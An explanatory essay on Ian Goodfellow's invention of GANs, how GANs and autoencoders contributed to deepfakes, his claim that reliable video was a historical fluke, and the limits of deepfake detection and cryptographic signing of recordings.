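# Ian Goodfellow on GANs, deepfakes and trust in video

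## Generative adversarial networks and their part in deepfakes

Ian Goodfellow is an American computer scientist best known for inventing the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a way of making realistic images by training two neural networks against each other. He was the lead author of the paper that introduced it, *Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014). A few years later he began to speak publicly about what machine-made images would do to trust in video. In November 2017, he said in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *AI Could Set Us Back 100 Years* (2017) that it had been "a little bit of a fluke, historically" that people could treat video as evidence. The following February, MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018) reported his view that technology alone would not solve the problem and that children should learn critical thinking,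 for instance in debating classes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ian Goodfellow*, an interview released in April 2019, he predicted that people would come to expect a cryptographic signature, or something like it, before they believed a recording. Goodfellow worked at the AI company OpenAI from March 2016 to March 2017 and made all three statements later, while at Google Brain, a Google research group he left in 2019.

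Synthetic media are images, audio or video that software has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media, made with machine learning, that shows a person or an event convincingly but falsely. The word comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who at the end of 2017 was posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Those videos were not made with GANs, although GANs were then the fashionable method of generating images and contributed a good deal to later deepfakes.

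### Training two networks against each other

A generative model is a program that trains on examples, such as photographs of faces, and then produces new ones. The hard part is measuring how wrong its output is. In 2014 some of Goodfellow's fellow students in Montreal planned to do this statistically, by checking that the generated images had the right average brightness, then the right correlation between every pair of pixels, then the right product for every triplet. In Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025), Goodfellow recalled telling them that no graphics card could hold that many triplets. He suggested letting a second neural network learn which thousand or so features were worth checking. His friends objected that training one network was hard enough.

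That second network is the discriminator. Its input is an image and its output is a probability, between 0 and 1, that the image came from the real data. The first network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image. Training goes round a loop:

1. Feed random numbers through the generator to get a batch of fakes, and draw an equal batch of real images.
2. Run both batches through the discriminator, and adjust its weights so that its probabilities rise on the real images and fall on the fakes.
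3. Make a fresh batch of fakes and run them through the discriminator. This time leave the discriminator alone and adjust the generator's weights, so that the probabilities on the fakes rise.
4. Go back to the first step.

The third step works because the discriminator is a differentiable function. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight in a network affects the final error, runs backwards through the discriminator into the generator. The generator therefore never receives a real photograph, only a signal about how to change its output to raise the discriminator's probability. Once training ends, the developer discards the discriminator and keeps the generator.

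Both adjustments act on one quantity, which the discriminator D maximises and the generator G minimises:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is the random input, G(z) is the fake made from it, and E stands for an average over many draws. Neither logarithm can exceed zero. The first reaches zero when D gives real images a probability of 1, and the second when D gives fakes a probability of 0, so a better discriminator means a higher total. The generator cannot affect the first term, but it lowers the second by producing fakes that D rates as probably real.

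In practice, training with this form of the objective stalls at the start, when the fakes are so bad that D rejects nearly all of them and the second term hardly changes whatever the generator does. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. Both versions have the same end point, but when D gives a fake a 0.01 probability of being real, the new version's gradient is 99 times as large.

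What should a perfect discriminator answer? For a fixed generator the best possible one is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) is how often an image like x occurs in the real data and p_g(x) is how often it occurs in the generator's output. Suppose that faces with glasses make up 3% of the real photographs and 1% of the generated ones. The discriminator meets real and fake images in equal numbers, so three out of every four faces with glasses that it meets are real, and the best answer is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. That high score rewards the generator for producing more glasses. Once they reach 3% of its output as well, D* falls to 0.5, a coin toss. If the generator overshoots to 9%, D* drops to 0.25 and training pushes the share back down.

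When the generator produces every kind of image in the same proportion as the real data, the optimal discriminator, D*, outputs 0.5 for every image. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) proves that this is the best the generator can do. With D*, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. This divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical.

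The proof describes an ideal equilibrium, and little about trained systems follows from it. It assumes unlimited network capacity, a discriminator that reaches its optimum in every round, and a generator whose distribution can be adjusted directly. Real training adjusts weights, which shape the distribution only indirectly. Goodfellow and colleagues admitted that the guarantee did not extend to actual networks, and they named one way training could fail, "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns many different random inputs into the same image. Five years later, Goodfellow told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the settings in which theorists had proved convergence were still too restricted to explain the results people were getting. He also mentioned that generated faces at the time often had eyes of two different colours. The proof that an ideal discriminator ends up guessing at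 random is therefore no evidence that any given fake is undetectable. By 2025 he thought that what had seemed theoretical had partly come true in practice, since fakes could now be good enough that "it's really hard to tell", but he was talking about AI fakes in general, made by any method.

### From handwritten digits to invented celebrities

The images made by the first GANs would not have fooled anyone. Goodfellow wrote the original version in about an hour, mostly from an earlier project's code, and it produced recognisable handwritten digits. For the paper, his colleague Bing Xu added small grey faces. In *Ian Goodfellow*, a 2020 interview for the AI newsletter The Batch, Goodfellow said these were less impressive than they sound, because every face in the training set was centred and looked straight at the camera, and even very simple algorithms did well on it. The third training set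 consisted of colour pictures, 32 pixels square, of things like cars, cats and dogs, and the GAN trained on it produced no recognisable objects. Goodfellow recalled that researchers could tell this was "an exciting, new kind of crap" after years of looking at failed samples.

Goodfellow and colleagues also estimated how much probability each model gave to images held back from training. The GAN scored higher than the best of three rival methods on the digits (225 to 214) but lower on the faces (2,057 to 2,110). They cautioned that the estimate was noisy and unreliable in high dimensions, and claimed only that their samples were competitive with those of the better existing models.

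The paper closed with five ideas for future work:

- generating images to order, by giving both networks a label or other condition as an extra input;
- training another network to recover the random input behind a given image;
- filling in any missing part of an image from the rest;
- using the discriminator's features to train classifiers when labelled data are scarce;
- speeding up training.

Much of the 2014 list of possible extensions to GANs came about, but Goodfellow told The Batch that he had not foreseen translation from one domain of images to another. He gave the example of CycleGAN, which can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without training on matched pairs. Of the tasks GANs can do, this kind is the closest to face swapping, which replaces one person's face with another's while keeping the pose, expression and lighting. The 2014 list arguably included the basis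 for it. In pix2pix, an earlier translation system, the generator works from an input picture, and the discriminator receives that picture along with each real or fake result. This is the first item on the list, a conditional generative model, with a picture in place of the label. But nobody reading that term in 2014 would have thought of impersonation, and there is no sign that Goodfellow did.

Image quality improved fast. In 2015 a group at Facebook produced good high-resolution pictures by generating a small image and enlarging it in stages. DCGAN, published that November by Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala, produced realistic faces with a single model, and Goodfellow says the field took off from there. In 2017 researchers at the chip company Nvidia trained a GAN on photographs of celebrities and used it to generate pictures of imaginary celebrities, some of them convincing.

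StyleGAN followed in December 2018. An ordinary generator turns its random input directly into an image. StyleGAN's generator starts from a fixed pattern, the same for every image, and a separate network converts the random input into "style" settings that act at each layer, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*. Different layers control features at different scales, so an editor can change some features and leave others alone. In January 2019, Goodfellow posted links to five papers, from his own to StyleGAN, under the caption "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation" (reproduced in Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks*).

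These pictures made GANs famous, but they show people who do not exist. In their survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, Mirsky and Lee (2020) left out the synthesis of new faces because it had no clear attack goal. That is a little too hasty, since, as they point out themselves, an invented face can be used for a false account. But it cannot make a politician appear to say something they never said. The software has to reproduce a particular person to do that, and the first programs that did so for a mass audience came from elsewhere.

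### The first deepfakes had no discriminator

The Reddit user's software was a pair of autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Mirsky and Lee, and Li and colleagues, both describe the face-swap version as having one encoder shared by two decoders. To put Alice's face on Bob, the user collects many cropped pictures of both. All the pictures go through the shared encoder, then decoder A rebuilds Alice's and decoder B rebuilds Bob's. Training makes each output resemble its input as closely as possible.

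Because a single encoder serves both people, its code captures what their faces have in common, such as the direction of the head or the shape of an open mouth. Decoder A learns the features specific to Alice. To swap the faces, the software encodes each frame of Bob and sends the code to decoder A instead of Bob's decoder. Decoder A draws Alice's face with Bob's pose and expression, and the software pastes the result back into the video.

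The method uses no second network to check whether the output looks real. *OGAN* (2020), a paper on sabotaging face-swap software, defines the training error as the absolute pixel difference between the output and the original picture, counted only within the area of the face. A model trained on Alice and Bob is useless for anybody else, and *OGAN* reports that training takes several days on high-end graphics cards.

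GANs did not create deepfakes. The 2018 BuzzFeed video of Barack Obama, which did much to alert the public to the danger, also came from the Reddit user's software, according to Mirsky and Lee. An earlier Obama fake, made by researchers in 2017, did not use a GAN either. A network predicted mouth shapes from audio, and the system then built the mouth by blending existing frames of Obama with similar shapes. The first automated face-swapping systems appeared between 2004 and 2008. *The GANfather* was about right in February 2018 when it said that GANs "didn't create this problem, but they'll make it worse", referring to face-swapped pornography and faked politicians. Goodfellow had similarly said at the end of 2017, "We're speeding up things that are already possible."

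The second half of the magazine's sentence was also correct. Goodfellow (2017) illustrates a known weakness of pixel-by-pixel error in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* with a model that predicts the next frame in a video of a turning head. The head could move to any of several slightly different positions. A model that minimises the average squared error predicts the mean of them all, so the eyes blur and the ears almost vanish. Adding a GAN loss fixes this, because a discriminator easily identifies a blurred average as fake but accepts any one of the sharp possibilities.

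Hobbyists soon applied the same remedy to face swaps. A program called FaceSwap-GAN kept the autoencoder design and added an adversarial loss for realism, and DeepFaceLab, one of the most popular tools, later offered adversarial training as an option. GAN-based systems were also among the early ones to work on any pair of faces without fresh training, which removed the main practical obstacle. Systems for puppeteering a whole person relied even more heavily on GANs. Mirsky and Lee describe one that turns a stick-figure skeleton into frames of a chosen person dancing, and a talking-head system with three discriminators: one for single frames, one for the video and one for the match between lips and sound. By 2020 GANs were widespread in deepfake research, although they had first been added to improve methods that already worked.

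### What replaced GANs

Goodfellow rightly no longer regards GANs as the leading method. He told Le Random in November 2025 that they got image generation going but were eventually superseded by ideas that avoided the complication of a second network. His friends had raised a fair objection to that complication in 2014. Goodfellow also correctly said that GANs "haven't totally died", because adversarial training remains a component of many image generators.

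Diffusion models are the successors to GANs. To train one, developers repeatedly add a little random noise to a real image until only noise is left, and a network learns to predict that noise so that it can remove it. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Training doesn't require balancing two competing networks, because the right answer at each step is the noise that the developers added. Li and colleagues credit diffusion methods with the best current results in face swapping too, both in realism and in keeping the person recognisable.

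Diffusion models are slower than GANs because they run their network many times for each image, while a GAN runs its generator once. Fast generation was one of the things Goodfellow designed GANs for, and it is also the main reason that discriminators have come back. *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2025) starts from a finished diffusion model and retrains it in three stages, the last of them adversarial, until it can produce each new stretch of video in a single pass. The discriminator is a copy of the diffusion network with extra output layers that produce its score. During training the generator builds each video from its own earlier frames, as it will in use, and the discriminator then scores all the frames at once. *One-Forcing* (2026), a paper on the same problem, lists several more systems of this type. *SeedVR2* (2025), a model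 for restoring damaged or low-resolution video, builds on a version of the method whose loss comes from the 2014 paper. That loss is the substitute objective that Goodfellow and colleagues adopted to get past the stall at the start of training, with a stabilising term added.

*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) uses a GAN loss for a purpose other than speed. It takes image generators that have finished training and trains them further, adding a GAN loss to their ordinary diffusion loss. The GAN loss applies only in the later, less noisy steps, because before that there is no meaningful picture to judge. The discriminator gives a score instead of a probability, so the loss no longer uses the logarithms in the original 2014 formula, but the contest between the two networks is the same.

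The return to single-pass generation matters more for deepfakes than the change of method. Mirsky and Lee were already warning in 2020 about impersonation in live conversation. A video generator that needs only one pass per frame can keep up with a call, which is hard for one that needs dozens.

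## The claim that reliable video evidence was a historical fluke

Goodfellow made his remark about video on 7 November 2017 at EmTech MIT, a technology conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He said there that fake images that could fool people used to take enormous resources, and that GANs were making them easier to produce. He thought people would have to be more sceptical about news, and perhaps get used to disbelieving most of the multimedia they saw online. Offstage, in the interview with MIT Technology Review, he called reliable video a fluke and added that AI was "closing some of the doors" that his generation was used to having open. He did not present this as a catastrophe, saying that societies had once informed themselves without photographs or video and might have to get used to that again.

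The magazine wrote the headline about AI setting news back 100 years. The article doesn't quote Goodfellow giving that figure, and the figure doesn't fit his argument very well, because newspapers had been printing photographs for decades by 1917.

Goodfellow had been more specific a few months earlier. The Economist's *Fake news*, published on 1 July 2017, opens with a video in which the French singer Françoise Hardy, then 73 but looking about 20, speaks in the voice of Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Donald Trump. The artist Mario Klingemann made the wobbly, pixelated video in a few days on a desktop computer, using a GAN. When the magazine pressed Goodfellow for an estimate, he suggested that very plausible YouTube fakes might be possible within three years. Others thought it could take longer. Goodfellow gave the interview before leaving OpenAI in March 2017, so the three years ended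 by about March 2020.

### What a clip proves

Goodfellow never laid his argument out step by step, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Footage is strong evidence of an event only if such footage is much likelier to turn up when the event happened than when it did not.
2. Faking video used to be expensive, so convincing footage of things that never happened was rare.
3. Generative models make faking cheap.
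4. Footage on its own therefore proves less than it used to.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the comparison exact:

odds after the clip = odds before × P(clip | event) / P(clip | no event)

P(clip | event) is the chance that a clip like this would reach the viewer if the event happened, and P(clip | no event) is the chance that it would reach her if the event didn't happen. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

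Here is an example with invented numbers. A viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, which makes the odds 1 to 9. If he did take it, there is a 50% chance that a clip like the one she then sees would surface. How far the clip should move her depends on how likely such a clip was without a bribe:

| Chance of such a clip if there was no bribe | Likelihood ratio | Her belief after seeing it |
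|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 98% |
| 1% | 50 | 85% |
| 10% | 5 | 36% |
| 50% | 1 | 10% |

If the chance of a fake is 0.1%, the clip is close to proof. At 10%, it still more than triples her belief that the minister is guilty, but she should think the minister is probably innocent. The clip is worthless only in the last row. The argument supports Goodfellow's claim that people can no longer rely on video, but it doesn't justify ignoring video altogether. Phone cameras make it more likely that somebody films a real bribe, but they don't help much. With a 10% chance of a fake, her belief would reach only 53% even if every real bribe were filmed.

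The philosopher Don Fallis uses the same ratio to argue, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Atencia-Linares and Artiga explain in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) that, by his measure, a signal carries more information about something when its likelihood ratio is higher. Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes, some of which look very like venomous coral snakes. The more king snakes there are, the less a predator can infer from the colouring, although the coral snakes haven't changed.

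It is hard to estimate how likely a clip is to exist if the event it shows never happened. This chance is different from the share of online content that is fake. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of what people widely view on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (October 2026), but that figure is little help in judging a particular video of a minister taking a bribe. Harris (2022) argues in *Real Fakes* that what matters is how prone an environment is to contain fakes that are both convincing and relevant. Most deepfakes are pornographic, for example, and these give viewers little reason to doubt a video of a politician's speech. The ability to fake video can't be enough to destroy its value as evidence either, since anyone can lie and people still learn things from what others tell them.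 Motive matters too. A clip of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, because people have more reason to fake the slur even though both are equally easy to fake.

The argument so far concerns what viewers should conclude from a video, and people don't always reason that way. Knowing that a video is fake should stop it from changing their beliefs, but in the three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (January 2026), a deepfaked admission of guilt shifted people's beliefs about the speaker even when they had seen a warning, believed it and knew the video was fake. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, likewise argues that the believability of visual misinformation doesn't necessarily depend on its technical quality.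 Fakes can evidently do harm that Goodfellow's argument about evidence doesn't cover.

### Forgery before AI

The history of photography counts against the idea that fakes used to be rare. Goodfellow conceded part of this at EmTech when he said that people had been Photoshopping images without AI. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, gives much older examples. Nineteenth-century landscape photographers routinely combined separate negatives of land and sky. After the Paris Commune fell in 1871, Eugène Appert sold pictures of its supposed atrocities, which he made by photographing the real streets, posing actors separately and putting communards' heads on the actors' bodies. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War. Alarm about faked photographs is also old. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who had passed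 off multiple exposures as photographs of spirits, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?"

Habgood-Coote, following the historian Andie Tucher, credits journalists with making news photographs trustworthy. In the 1880s reporters commonly added false details to give a story colour. By the late 1890s they had built a professional identity around reproducing facts, and "fake" had become a term of abuse, which newspaper photographers used against colleagues who manipulated their pictures. If that is right, the trustworthiness of news pictures was only partly a fluke. The tools for faking them happened to be clumsy, but journalists had also worked to earn people's trust.

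The premise that video was hard to fake holds up better. A film in 1898 could pass off a toy boat as a battleship, but nobody could have faked footage of a known politician taking a bribe. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, gives a good explanation of why trust did not collapse after two decades of Photoshop: people who doubted a photograph could ask for the video. In late 2019, for example, a journalist looked for footage to check a picture that seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger on stage, and the footage showed something slightly different. Once video is as easy to fake as a photograph, people have no obvious next medium to turn to.

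More video may not help either. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Journalists then found two recordings from different angles. Rini argues that these settled the matter because nobody thought anyone could fake such footage overnight. In the bribery example, two independent clips with a likelihood ratio of 5 each would multiply to 25 and raise the viewer's belief to 74%. But a forger who can generate one angle can generate another, in which case the clips are not independent, so the second adds very little.

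Another objection is that deception doesn't require forgery, because an old clip with a false caption is often enough. The Economist reported in 2017 that Amnesty International's verification team mostly caught old videos relabelled as new atrocities. Camille François of Graphika, a firm that analyses disinformation, said in Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* (2019) that well-funded campaigns didn't bother with fakes because "it's not efficient", and stole or repurposed real content instead.

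This limits the argument for some kinds of footage. Many old clips show explosions and burning buildings, so the chance of seeing such a clip when the claimed event had not happened was never as low as 0.1%. But relabelling works only with existing footage, and it leaves traces. Amnesty compares the landscape in a video with Google Earth and the weather with records for the claimed date. An old clip from somewhere else can fail both checks, whereas a forger with a video generator can specify terrain and weather that match. Easy synthesis makes the most difference for footage of a particular person doing a particular thing, where relabelling was least useful.

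### The three-year forecast

Goodfellow's estimate was reasonable when he gave it. In 2016, researchers in Germany and California had already presented Face2Face, a system that let an actor control George W. Bush's face on a screen in real time. In 2020, Knowable Magazine reported that hobbyists had filled YouTube with "startlingly lifelike video spoofs" of people like Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin. That roughly meets the forecast, which was only about what might be possible.

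That standard was generous, though. Rini wrote in August 2020 that the output still wasn't "entirely convincing", and mentioned blurred jawlines and odd blinking. Some of the best-known spoofs also relied on human talent. The comedian Jordan Peele voiced Obama in BuzzFeed's fake.

Forgers with a serious purpose were still struggling to make convincing fakes in 2022. During Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky ordering his troops to surrender. Habgood-Coote points out that his head was off-centre and didn't match the colour of his neck, and most viewers quickly recognised the hoax. Atencia-Linares and Artiga argued that year that a convincing deepfake still required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, considerable time and a lot of good footage of both people. Goodfellow's timing was about right for the best spoofs but several years too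 early for fakes that anybody could make to order.

That argument from cost no longer holds. *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* (June 2026) describes entire videos made from a single text prompt and commercial tools that offer the technology to the public. According to *From AI labels to trust* (October 2026), recent systems can produce highly realistic video that closely resembles human-made footage. Goodfellow's argument requires little more than that faking be cheap, so it doesn't matter whether these systems use GANs.

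### The same clip from two sources

The cost of faking images was never the only safeguard. Atencia-Linares and Artiga borrow others from biology, where animals' signals also stay honest because sender and receiver want the same thing, because the body limits how far an animal can bluff, or because others punish cheats. Similarly, people often use photographs simply to inform each other, on eBay or in a family album, and newspapers deal severely with photographers who doctor their work. Habgood-Coote reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. He argues that anyone who learns something from a recording relies on a social practice of making, editing and publishing recordings, and on the norms that govern it. Deepfakes break those norms, but so do misleading edits and false captions, and he sees the damage as a matter of degree.

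These are good reasons to think that a fake can be unlikely even when it is easy to make, and the likelihood ratio can easily account for them. But they apply much more strongly to some clips than to others. Suppose the bribery clip comes from an anonymous account opened last week, whose owner has no reputation to lose and is hard to punish. If the chance of such a post without a bribe is 10%, the viewer's belief rises to 36%, as before.

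Now suppose an international news agency publishes the same file. If the bribe took place, the agency might have only a 20% chance of obtaining footage, checking it and running it. Without a bribe, the chance of it running such a clip might be 0.1%, because a fake would damage its reputation and somebody would probably lose their job. These numbers, which are also invented, give a ratio of 200 and a belief of 96%.

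Viewers seem to draw only part of this distinction. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (August 2026) describes an experiment with about a thousand people. Participants thought a video gave more reliable information when the alleged witness behind it seemed highly credible, but they didn't think it was any less likely to be a deepfake. By the logic of the example, the witness's credibility should usually have affected both judgements.

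Knowing who published a clip makes it less likely to be fake only if the publisher would lose something by releasing a fake. In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, CBS News reports. President Trump initially suggested that the missile might have been another country's, and Iran released video as evidence that it was American. The source of the video was known, but Iran had an obvious interest in blaming the United States.

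The agency also faces the viewer's problem before the viewer does. If its own camera operator shot the clip, it knows where the footage came from. If it found the clip on the anonymous account, it starts at 36% like everyone else and needs evidence besides the footage to become more certain.

### Going back to testimony

If a clip is only as reliable as the person who vouches for it, video has become a kind of testimony. Rini compares its authority to that of a painting. Goodfellow thought society could cope with this because it had coped before. Rini is less confident, because testimony now depends on recordings, which she calls an "epistemic backstop". For months in 1974 Richard Nixon denied any foreknowledge of the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Usually the possibility of a recording is enough to encourage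 accuracy, because people who describe a public event know that somebody may have filmed it. If they can dismiss any recording as a deepfake, they have less reason to be accurate, and testimony becomes less reliable just when people need it to replace video.

Habgood-Coote doubts that recordings are so fundamental. He suggests that different sources of testimony can check one another, so it would not be such a disaster if video became one more source. That seems right as a general point about knowledge, and it supports Goodfellow. But Rini's reply holds even if recordings are not fundamental. Nobody alive is used to living without them, she argues, and the old habits may not suit a world of instant global communication. She also observes that nineteenth-century societies were especially likely to disbelieve people from marginalised groups, and that reliable video has sometimes helped such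 people challenge public disbelief, as with smartphone footage of police brutality against Black Americans. Societies did manage before video, as Goodfellow said, but they worked less well for people who were less likely to be believed.

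## Detecting fakes and signing real recordings

In his 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goodfellow suggested that phones could sign everything they record, which would give viewers a reason to trust a genuine video. He did not think society would have to fall back on testimony alone. He also warned against relying on software to detect fake pictures and videos. MIT Technology Review's accounts from 2017 and 2018 include no proposal from him for authenticating recordings. The Economist suggested in July 2017 that a trusted organisation, or the recording device itself, could sign media with a key that nobody else has, but it didn't attribute the idea to him.

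Detection means judging from a file's content whether it is fake. Authentication means showing where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it, without judging its content.

### The danger of a good detector

Goodfellow doubted that anyone would ever be able to "look at the pixels of a photo" and say for sure whether it was real. He gave no argument for this in the interview, but his own theory suggests the same, since even the best discriminator could do no better than chance against a perfect generator. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because pixels sometimes do reveal a fake, as when Zelensky's head didn't match his neck. But they can't prove that a picture is real, because a careful enough forger could produce the same pixels as a camera.

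Even very good analysis only removes reasons for doubt. The Economist gives the example of Nvidia's 2014 work on photographs of the Apollo 11 Moon landing. By simulating how light bounces, Nvidia showed that the odd lighting on Buzz Aldrin's space suit, which conspiracy theorists had blamed on film lamps, was reflected sunlight. This refuted one argument that the photographs were fake, but it couldn't by itself prove that they were taken on the Moon.

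Goodfellow also thought that detection could be dangerous. If a fake gets past a really good detector, he said, it becomes more credible than if nobody had built the detector. Suppose a website receives 900 real videos and 100 fakes, and its detector is right about 95% of each. It passes 855 of the real videos and only 5 of the fakes, so viewers have good reason to trust what it passes. Then forgers learn to get more of their fakes through:

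| | Real videos passed | Fakes passed | Share of passed videos that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Detector works as advertised | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Half the fakes get through | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |
| Every fake gets through | 855 | 100 | 10.5% |

In the last row, the detector still rejects 45 real videos but no longer stops any fakes, so the share of fakes is slightly higher than it was with no detector. Viewers don't know about the change, so they still assume the share is 0.6% when it is about 18 times as high.

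The website might still be right to use a detector. When it works as advertised, it stops 95 fakes but gives the five it misses undeserved credibility. Even when half the fakes get through, viewers see half as many as before. The damage comes from telling people that a video has passed. Goodfellow made a similar distinction. He expected systems that people could use "behind the scenes" to estimate what was going on, but maybe not in court for a definitive analysis. For example, a platform could use a detector's scores to decide which videos its staff should look at first, without telling anyone that the rest are genuine.

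Another reason for caution in court is that the detector rejects some real videos. Even when it works as advertised, it rejects 45 of them along with the 95 fakes, so about a third of the videos it labels fake are real.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

A 95% success rate is generous for material that people come across online. Researchers often report a detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, lists one detector with an AUC of around 99% on two standard laboratory collections but only 80–81% on WildDeepfake, a collection taken from the internet.

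In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that detectors did worse on political material. They tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025, all with outside verification. The best detector from a university or government reached 74.78% on images and 73.67% on videos. Paid tools generally did better. Adjusting the score at which a detector labels something as fake could improve accuracy, but this required more expertise than ordinary users have.

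This is partly because laboratory pictures are too clean. One widely used set of real faces is sharp and high-resolution, whereas most of the images Lin and colleagues collected were fairly low quality, probably because platforms shrink uploads to make them load faster. Shrinking and compression remove fine detail and add flaws. Detectors may also have learned shortcuts, meaning quirks of a particular collection that happen to separate its fakes from its real items. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress in detection to these shortcuts.

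Even the best detectors make many mistakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested them on material that circulated in 2024, and no commercial product reached 90% accuracy on images, audio or video. The best commercial result on images was 82%. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) then reached 81% with a simple classifier built on a general-purpose vision model, almost eliminating the commercial lead. If one item in ten were fake, and a detector correctly classified 82% of the real items and 82% of the fakes, about two-thirds of the items it labelled fake would be real. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that deliberate alterations can also defeat detectors that otherwise perform well.

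### Trained eyes

People can get better at spotting at least one kind of fake, AI-generated faces. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained 45 people and tested them before and after on faces that did not appear in the training. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* that the training had six blocks of 96 tasks. Participants learned whether each face was real or AI-generated, then rated it for a general quality such as symmetry, attractiveness or memorability.

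The researchers never told participants how these qualities differed between AI and real faces. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. Untrained people often suspect the odd-looking faces, which are more likely to be real.

*People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, reports that after training, participants were much better at picking out the AI face from a group of three. Their average accuracy rose from 40%, slightly above the 33% expected from guessing, to 80%. Every participant improved, and several came close to 100%. A control study showed that the improvement did not come simply from retaking the test. A Canadian laboratory got equally strong results, and the training worked just as well online.

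This is a large effect for about an hour of practice, but it probably wouldn't help much with a fake video of a politician. All the AI faces came from StyleGAN3, a later version of the GAN described earlier, and the researchers don't yet know whether the training works for other generators or how long it lasts. Participants in the three-face test also knew that exactly one face was fake, which nobody knows when scrolling through a news feed. Most importantly, the participants learned to notice that invented faces are unusually average. A deepfake of Barack Obama copies a particular man's features, so it should look as distinctive as he does.

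Hany Farid, who has far more practice than any of the participants, has lost confidence in his ability to spot deepfakes by eye. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) summarises a June profile in the New York Times, which reported that he had begun to fail his own tests. In July he said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). He still trusts his full investigations, but they take time, and he told a Berkeley class that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over" on social media.

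When Farid testifies in court that a video is fake, he names the specific traces his team looked for and shows the jury that they found them, as he explained in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*. He doesn't rely on a computer's score alone, so his testimony is less at odds with Goodfellow's advice than it may seem. Another expert can examine the same traces and dispute them, which is hard to do with only a score. This kind of testimony can establish that a video is fake, but a video in which no traces are found could still be fake.

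### How a phone could sign a video

Signing a recording works the same way whatever the recording shows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number, the private key, into a chip in the phone. It also issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to one of its phones.
2. When the owner records a video, the phone computes a hash of the file. This is a number that serves as a fingerprint, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one.
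3. The chip uses the private key to turn the hash into a digital signature. The phone attaches the signature and the certificate to the video.
4. Anyone who wants to check the video computes its hash again and uses the public key to see whether the signature matches. They also check that the manufacturer issued the certificate and has not revoked it.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows why only the phone can do the third step while anyone can do the fourth. Let the private key be 7 and the public key be the pair of numbers 3 and 33, and suppose that the hash of the video is 4. The phone raises 4 to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

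4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The signature is therefore 16. The verifier raises it to the power of 3 and again keeps the remainder:

16³ mod 33 = 4

This matches the hash, so the video passes. If someone edits the video and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. The forger would need the private key to sign the edited version. Working it out from the public key means splitting 33 into its prime factors, 3 and 11. That is easy, but real RSA keys use numbers of over 600 digits, which are vastly harder to factor.

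### What a signature proves

Goodfellow said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that signing would show that somebody who knew the phone's private key had signed the image and uploaded it to a particular server at a particular time. He said it would not prove that the image was real.

The timestamp has to come from the server, because the phone's owner can change the phone's clock. It proves only that the file existed by that time, but it can still expose an old clip with a false caption. If the server received a video three years ago, the video can't show yesterday's attack. A signature doesn't help when the scene itself is staged, and a phone that films a deepfake on a screen will put a valid signature on the recording.

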